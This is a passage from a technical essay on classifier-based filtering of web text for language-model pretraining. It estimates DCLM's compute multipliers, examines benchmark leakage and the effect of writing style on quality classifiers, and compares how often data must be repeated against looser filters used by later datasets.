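The estimate also uses the rate at which models trained on filtered data improve with compute. The multiplier depends on the rate for unfiltered data, which the paper doesn't measure at this scale because it has no 7B-2x run without the filter. If models trained on unfiltered data improve more slowly, matching the filter's gain would take more than twice the compute. On FineWeb-Edu, for instance, doubling the tokens added only 3.2 points. At that rate, a gain of 4.4 points would take 2.6 times the compute.

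Results from the smaller scales avoid this problem. Li and colleagues trained separate models on DCLM-Baseline and the original RefinedWeb, which has no classifier filtering, at four 1x scales from 400M to 7B. Interpolating linearly between neighboring RefinedWeb scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough estimate of how much compute a model trained on RefinedWeb would need to match each DCLM-Baseline model.

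| DCLM-Baseline run | CORE | Its compute (FLOPs) | RefinedWeb compute for the same CORE | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 18.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 |
| 1B-1x | 30.2 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 |
| 3B-1x | 37.1 | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 2.9 |

These multipliers cover the whole DCLM pipeline, not just the filter. At 1B-1x, the team's RefinedWeb reproduction scored 27.5 without any filter and the original scored 25.1, so better extraction and other changes supplied nearly half of the gain. The filter's own multiplier at that scale is closer to 1.6. At 7B-1x, the reproduction and the original both scored 39.7, so the filter accounts for the whole gain. The apparent rise from 2.1 to 2.9 is too small to establish a trend, given the noise in single runs.

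The savings are larger when the starting dataset is worse. A 3B-1x model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 37.1 on CORE, the same as a 7B-1x model trained on C4 with six times as much compute. Both models used one standardized set of training recipes, but the saving comes from better text extraction, cleaning and removal of duplicates as well as from the filter.

DCLM-Baseline also did well against FineWeb-Edu, another classifier-filtered dataset. After training on 0.14 trillion tokens, the DCLM-Baseline model scored 44.1 on CORE, 38.3 on MMLU and 25.0 on EXTENDED. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 41.9, 37.3 and 24.5 after 0.28 trillion. The DCLM-Baseline model scored higher on CORE with half the tokens, so the compute multiplier on CORE is at least 2. Its leads on MMLU and EXTENDED are small enough to be noise. At the 400M-1x scale, FineWeb-Edu scored slightly higher on CORE, 18.3 against 18.0.

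The filter raised the MMLU score by 12.8 points in these runs, which is evidence that better text helps, but converting that gain into a compute multiplier would require a longer unfiltered run. The unfiltered model scored 25.5%, about what guessing would give, and we can't tell from that score whether the model would begin to improve after one more doubling of compute or after four.

The filter's value also depends on the training recipe. In the four runs, it added 2.7 CORE points at the lower learning rate and 4.4 at the higher one, although Li and colleagues describe the gains from filtering and from a better learning rate as independent. A developer with a poorly tuned recipe might therefore see less benefit from the filter.

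### A direct measurement

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supplies the missing unfiltered runs. It introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a filter that picks web pages resembling the questions in chosen benchmarks. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, not their test sets. A transformer first converts the questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. BETR then ranks the documents by similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. Finally, a fastText classifier learns to recognize the top 10% of the sample, so that it can score the full pool with little compute.

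To compare BETR with other filters, the researchers trained 53 models on each dataset, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each of ten tasks, they fitted one curve that predicts how well a model of a given size and token count encodes the task's text, and another that converts this measure into accuracy. Together, the curves predict the accuracy each dataset would give at any compute budget, with the best model size for that budget. They then divided the accuracy range into small steps, calculated the ratio of the compute two datasets need to reach each step, and averaged the ratios.

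The researchers used the RefinedWeb reproduction both unfiltered and filtered with DCLM's fastText classifier, keeping the top 10% of tokens. On the ten-task average, the classifier's multiplier over unfiltered text was 2.6. On Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, a version of the classifier retrained for that data had a multiplier of 1.9. Nemotron-CC contains 1.9 trillion tokens of text that a language model rephrased, and it produces better models before any further filtering, so a filter has less room to improve it.

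BETR's own compute multipliers give the same figures for the DCLM classifier. BETR achieved 4.7 over unfiltered text on both pools. Over the DCLM classifier, it achieved 1.8 on the RefinedWeb reproduction and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. The classifier's multiplier over unfiltered text is therefore 4.7 / 1.8 ≈ 2.6 on the RefinedWeb reproduction and 4.7 / 2.5 ≈ 1.9 on Nemotron-CC. This checks the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, because all the numbers come from the same fitted curves.

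The average conceals very large differences between tasks.

| Task | What it tests | DCLM classifier's multiplier over no filter |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 8.7 |
| MMLU (reformulated) | Exams in 57 subjects | 5.7 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 3.2 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a story | 1.9 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 1.9 |
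| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 1.2 |
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 1.1 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 1.0 |

The filter saved nine-tenths of the compute on school science but none on physical common sense. A reference set of clear explanations and instructions presumably favors pages that explain science, though it helps much less with trivia. The 2.6 figure is not directly comparable with the estimates from DCLM's own runs, because CORE has a different mix of tasks and uses rescaled scores.

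The MMLU figure comes from a reformulated version of the test, on which accuracy rises smoothly instead of staying at chance and then climbing. On the ordinary version, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens scored 27.4% without the filter and 52.8% with it. The unfiltered model reached 54.6% with 1.4 trillion tokens, so at that size it needed somewhat less than ten times the compute to match the filtered model. The filter looks much better on MMLU alone than it does on CORE.

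BETR also shows how a high multiplier can mislead. Its multiplier of 4.7 was measured on the tasks it targeted. On 39 other tasks, after training on 1.4 trillion tokens, the targeted model averaged 44.2, the same as the unfiltered model, while the DCLM-filtered model averaged 46.3. DCLM's classifier had no explicit target, but Li and colleagues chose its reference set by comparing benchmark scores, which is a milder form of targeting. The DCLM-filtered model's lead on the 39 tasks is reassuring, although those tasks come from DCLM's own evaluation suite.

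These estimates suggest that, for training runs up to about 10²² FLOPs, the filter alone improves the average score on a broad set of language tasks as much as two to three times the compute would. That is a large gain for one step that takes little compute. Dividing 6.6 by 2.6 would not give the share due to other causes, because Llama 3's text was not the unfiltered text in these experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the gains usually credited to better algorithms, and that earlier estimates mostly left data quality out. The four DCLM runs support that view slightly. Without the filter, the better learning rate added 1.4 CORE points, a third of what the filter added at that learning rate. However, one training setting is a poor proxy for all progress in model design.

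### The cost of curation

None of these ratios includes the compute used to find the filter. Li and colleagues estimate that their runs took about 1.2 million H100 hours in total. They tracked 859,000 hours of training, including 713,000 for 7B models, and attribute the rest of the total to untracked work such as failed runs.

At the speed of the 7B-1x runs, the 2.6-trillion-token run would take about 70,000 H100 hours. The whole project used 1.2 million, about 17 times as much. If the multiplier of 2.6 held for such a long run, unfiltered text would need 182,000 hours to reach the same scores, so the filter would save 112,000. It would then take about eleven runs of that size to save as much compute as the project used. This comparison is harsh, since the project's total also includes the compute for the benchmark, the comparisons with other datasets and the trained models. The team also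 released the dataset and classifier, so other developers can get the saving without repeating the experiments.

Developers still have to score a new crawl before they can filter it. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that running a fastText classifier over 15 trillion tokens takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPUs. A classifier built on a language model would need about 6,000 H100 hours for the same text, which is more than a 7B-1x training run takes but less than a tenth of the time for the 2.6-trillion-token run.

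## Where strict filtering stops helping

The fastText filter is estimated to improve a model as much as training with two to three times the compute. That estimate comes from benchmark scores in training runs too short to use up the good pages. If the filter favors pages that resemble the tests, the scores overstate how much it improves a model in general. Discarding nine documents out of ten can also leave so little text that the developer has to repeat the same pages many times in a longer training run.

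### Leaked questions and test-like pages

Ma and colleagues point out that instruction and question-and-answer text dominates the classifier's reference set, whereas earlier filters used encyclopedia articles and books. MMLU and the ARC science tests also consist of questions and answers. Higher scores could come from pages that explain things well, as a developer would hope, but they could also come from leaked copies of the test questions or from pages that merely share the tests' format.

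Li and colleagues checked for leaked test questions by searching DCLM-Baseline for documents that contained a question's last sentence and one of its answer options. They deleted the matching text and trained a new 7B-2x model. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, rose from 77.9 to 78.4. Rises this small are probably noise, but a model whose scores depended on copied questions would have lost points. The search would miss reworded questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* removes no leaked questions from Nemotron-CC, because matching word sequences cannot detect text that a language model has rephrased.

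The team also tried instruction tuning, a later stage of training on sample requests and good responses. It improved the model, which suggests that the filtered web pages had not already taught it everything such examples teach.

These checks leave the question of style open. A page headed "Why do leaves change color?" with a short, plain answer underneath copies no test question, so the search for overlaps wouldn't flag it. But a model trained on millions of such pages would learn to follow a question with a direct answer, and it could score higher than another model on question-and-answer tests without having learned more facts. The instruction-tuning result doesn't rule this out, because it compares one model before and after tuning. The objection concerns the gap between a model trained on filtered text and one trained on unfiltered text, so a better test would be to tune both and compare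 their answers.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared two 350-million-parameter German models, one pretrained on randomly chosen web text and the other on a quality-filtered selection. After pretraining on 100 billion tokens and instruction tuning, the first answered 9.1% of 1,000 prompts correctly and the second 14.2%. Instruction tuning should have made both models familiar with the form of the prompts, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the models were small, and the filters were not DCLM's.

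The multipliers for individual tasks support the same conclusion. The DCLM classifier's multiplier was only 1.1 on the short questions of WebQuestions, compared with 10.2 on ARC-Easy. The question-and-answer format can't explain that difference, so the subjects of the selected pages must matter too.

### Quality, style and subject

Nait Saada and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025 as *The data-quality illusion*, found that strict filtering raised test accuracy without making models better at predicting the reference set as a whole. To see why, they divided one reference set, a collection of knowledge-rich web documents, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. A strict filter therefore favors the part of the reference set that looks least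 like the ordinary web, which in this case was also the part closest in meaning to the ARC-Easy test.

The team used OpenOrca, another collection of instructions and answers, to pick the top 20% of a web corpus, which gave them enough text to train on without repetition. They then trained a second classifier with that selection as its reference set and kept the top 1% of the corpus. A model trained on the first selection reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the second reached 53.8%.

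The researchers also proposed a stricter definition of quality, under which dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text better than a model trained on B does. This can happen because training is imperfect and clean text can be easier to learn from. When the researchers damaged documents by shuffling their tokens, models trained on less damaged collections mostly predicted the more damaged ones better than models trained on those collections did. The pattern disappeared when they ranked collections by classifier score. They concluded that developers should see classifier filtering only as a way to align a model with its evaluations.

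The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Developers have little reason to care whether a model predicts spam well, so a filter could fail this test and still select the most useful pages. But the result undermines the idea that the score measures quality in general, and that a page scoring 0.9 is better for every purpose than one scoring 0.5.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tests how style alone affects classifier scores. The researchers had a 72-billion-parameter language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three BERT-based classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with two classifiers from Nvidia. At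 a cutoff of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages passed only after rewriting.

Some of the error came from the labels used to train the classifiers. When people rated 100 of the documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of the language model that had produced the labels. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

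The experiment didn't include DCLM's fastText classifier, and the same rewriting might not raise that classifier's scores, since its examples of good text are forum answers and instructions. The equivalent test would be to rewrite pages as ELI5 answers. Because the fastText classifier uses only words and word pairs, it is presumably at least as sensitive to phrasing as one built on BERT. But a higher score after rewriting isn't always a mistake. Nvidia's team had a language model rephrase web pages for Nemotron-CC because they expected this to produce better training text.

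A more practical problem is that a filter disfavors some subjects. Li and colleagues report weaker results on code and mathematics, which the benchmark's main scores hardly measure. Some of the loss may occur before the classifier runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) examines the cleaning rules that DeepMind introduced with its MassiveWeb dataset, some of which DCLM also uses. On web pages about mathematics, code and other technical subjects, the rules would remove 80–88% of the tokens, or about 1.8 trillion. Rules written for prose tend to remove code because it has many short lines and repeated symbols. Beam's developers therefore sorted pages by subject first and gave each subject its own filters.

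### How fast the good text runs out

Keeping 10% of pages has almost no downside in a 7B-1x run, which uses only 0.14 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens. Most of the discarded pages would have gone unused even without the filter.

Long training runs use more tokens than DCLM-Baseline contains. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Even 15 trillion would take about four passes through DCLM-Baseline (15 / 3.8 ≈ 3.9). But 85% of its documents are near-copies, and version 3 of *DataComp-LM* reports that removing them leaves about 1 trillion tokens. Nvidia's figures give a similar total. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su and colleagues count 4.4 trillion deduplicated original tokens in the dataset of the same name, four times as many as in DCLM, which implies about 1.1 trillion in DCLM.

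The average number of passes is

passes = D / (k × U)

where D is the number of training tokens, k the keep rate and U the number of distinct tokens that reach the classifier. If a keep rate of 10% leaves 1 trillion distinct tokens, U is about 10 trillion.

| Keep rate | Distinct tokens | Passes in a 0.14-trillion-token run | Passes in a 15-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 trillion | 0.14 | 15 |
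| 20% | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 4 trillion | 0.04 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 trillion | 0.01 | 1.5 |

This rough calculation assumes that low-scoring pages are as long, and as often copied, as high-scoring ones. Individual pages also differ widely from the averages, because a page with a hundred copies in the dataset appears a hundred times in each pass. By the same count, the DCLM team's long run, which used about 2.3 trillion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, already made a little over two passes through the distinct text.

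To limit a 15-trillion-token run to about four passes over its data, a developer would have to raise the keep rate to roughly 40% or find more text. The extra pages are of lower quality, which lowered the CORE score by 2.3 points at a keep rate of 20%, so the developer has to weigh that loss against the harm from repeating data.

### Repeated pages or worse pages

Repeating text a few times does little harm. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated and fresh text while holding the total number of tokens from a source fixed. Training twice on half as much Wikipedia text raised prediction error on Wikipedia only modestly, but heavier repetition raised it substantially. The effect on text from other sources was small.

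Training repeatedly on good text can also work better than training once on more text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found that, with suitable changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset could give better results than one pass through the unfiltered source, which was ten times larger. Both options use the same number of training tokens and therefore the same compute, which makes this the best evidence for keeping a strict filter in a moderately long run. The German experiments are consistent with this. A 350-million-parameter model trained for 200 billion tokens on the best filtered selection gave better answers than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion random tokens, and used about 30% less compute by the 6ND estimate.

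*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) mixed DCLM-Baseline with the unfiltered DCLM-Pool in five settings and found that training on unique unfiltered text beat repeating the strictly filtered text. The researchers think an intermediate filter would probably beat both. This seems to contradict the result of Fang and colleagues, but the two studies compared different choices. DCLM-Pool is about 60 times the size of DCLM-Baseline, so applying a strict filter to a limited sample of it can force far more than ten passes over the text that remains. The study also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text, meaning they learn the training pages so closely that their predictions on new text get worse.

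In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the effect of removing the filter altogether. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, the RefinedWeb rules kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of various sizes on each version, increasing the number of passes, and measured prediction error on three other collections of text.

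With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. A 15-million-parameter model never did as well with it as with most of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered ones, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened. The researchers think large models have enough capacity to learn from poor text without damaging what they learn from good text.

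They tested this explanation by adding text that was plainly bad. In one version, they added extra web pages with the words on each page shuffled. This hurt the smallest models, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, unless they outnumbered the real text by eight to one. At that ratio, the model hadn't caught up by 100 billion tokens, though its error was still falling. Shuffled pages still contain information about which words tend to appear together, such as "Paris" and "France".

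Mohri and colleagues compare the best result each dataset can reach with any amount of compute, not the results at equal compute. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict the multipliers of two to three, which describe the gain at a fixed compute budget. They estimated how much compute a model would need before unfiltered text from the whole of DCLM-Pool beat text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. They first measured this crossing point on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text did better, and about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens gave a crossing point near 10³⁰ FLOPs.

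That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Using that much compute on four passes through the pool would imply a model of about 170 trillion parameters (10³⁰ / (6 × 4 × 240 trillion)). The figure could be far off, because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size and small samples contain fewer duplicates than the full pool. It also concerns the RefinedWeb rules, which keep six times as much text as the full DCLM pipeline. A developer would have reason to loosen the 10% cut long before dropping all filters. The BETR experiments likewise found that larger models need less aggressive filtering. Small runs can easily miss this effect. For example, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, credit better data with a 12-fold gain in efficiency from 2019 to 2025, but at a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs,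 half that of DCLM's smallest scale.

### How later datasets loosened the cut

Nvidia released Nemotron-CC in December 2024, six months after DCLM, and designed it for long training runs. It has 6.3 trillion tokens, including rephrased text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens from the full dataset matched one trained on the same number of tokens from DCLM on MMLU. Nemotron-CC also has four times as much distinct web text as DCLM, which leaves more for longer runs.

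Nvidia then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. That took a little more than one pass through the dataset on average, while drawing the same amount from DCLM's distinct text would have taken about seven. The model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU, 3.1 on ARC-Challenge and 0.5 on average across ten tasks. The two models used about the same compute, but their recipes and the rest of their training text differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Nemotron-CC. The small average gain also suggests that a dataset shouldn't be judged by MMLU alone.

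Marin's 2026 pipeline replaces the single cutoff with quality bands. According to Held, the project gathered 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens and removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates across the whole collection. It then sorted the documents into 200 groups by 40 topics and five quality bands. The thresholds for the bands differ between prose, code and mathematics, so code isn't held to a standard meant for prose.

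The remaining decision is how often to sample from each group. The Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the sampling weights. The best pages can then appear several times in a run and weaker ones occasionally, whereas DCLM's filter either keeps a page or drops it. The small runs compare Marin's mixtures only with one another, so they can't be used to calculate a compute multiplier over DCLM-Baseline. Because the regression predicts benchmark scores, the method may favor text that resembles the tests, which is also an objection to DCLM's reference set. The weights also come from small models, which may need stricter filtering than large ones.

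*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) replaces both the text extractor and the quality filter with a language model. The model reads the raw code of each web page and, following a written description of useful training text, either turns the page into clean text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

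Loosening DCLM's classifier could not have produced that much text, because keeping every document that reaches it would give only about ten times what DCLM keeps. The rest must come from pages that DCLM's earlier stages removed, or from parts of pages that its extractor left out.

Models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters trained on the new text had up to 12.9% lower prediction error than models trained on the DCLM or Nemotron-CC selections. Running a large language model over the whole web would cost too much, so Liang trained a sequence of three small classifiers to imitate it, starting with a fastText model. The classifiers agreed with the large model on 94.6% of decisions about which pages to keep, and the text they selected lowered the best error observed by a further 5.3–9.1% at the two larger sizes. These figures can't be converted into a compute multiplier, because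 they measure prediction error and the best observed errors may come from runs of different lengths. The resulting dataset, Atlantic-CC, has 17.1 trillion tokens, enough for a 15-trillion-token run without a second pass.
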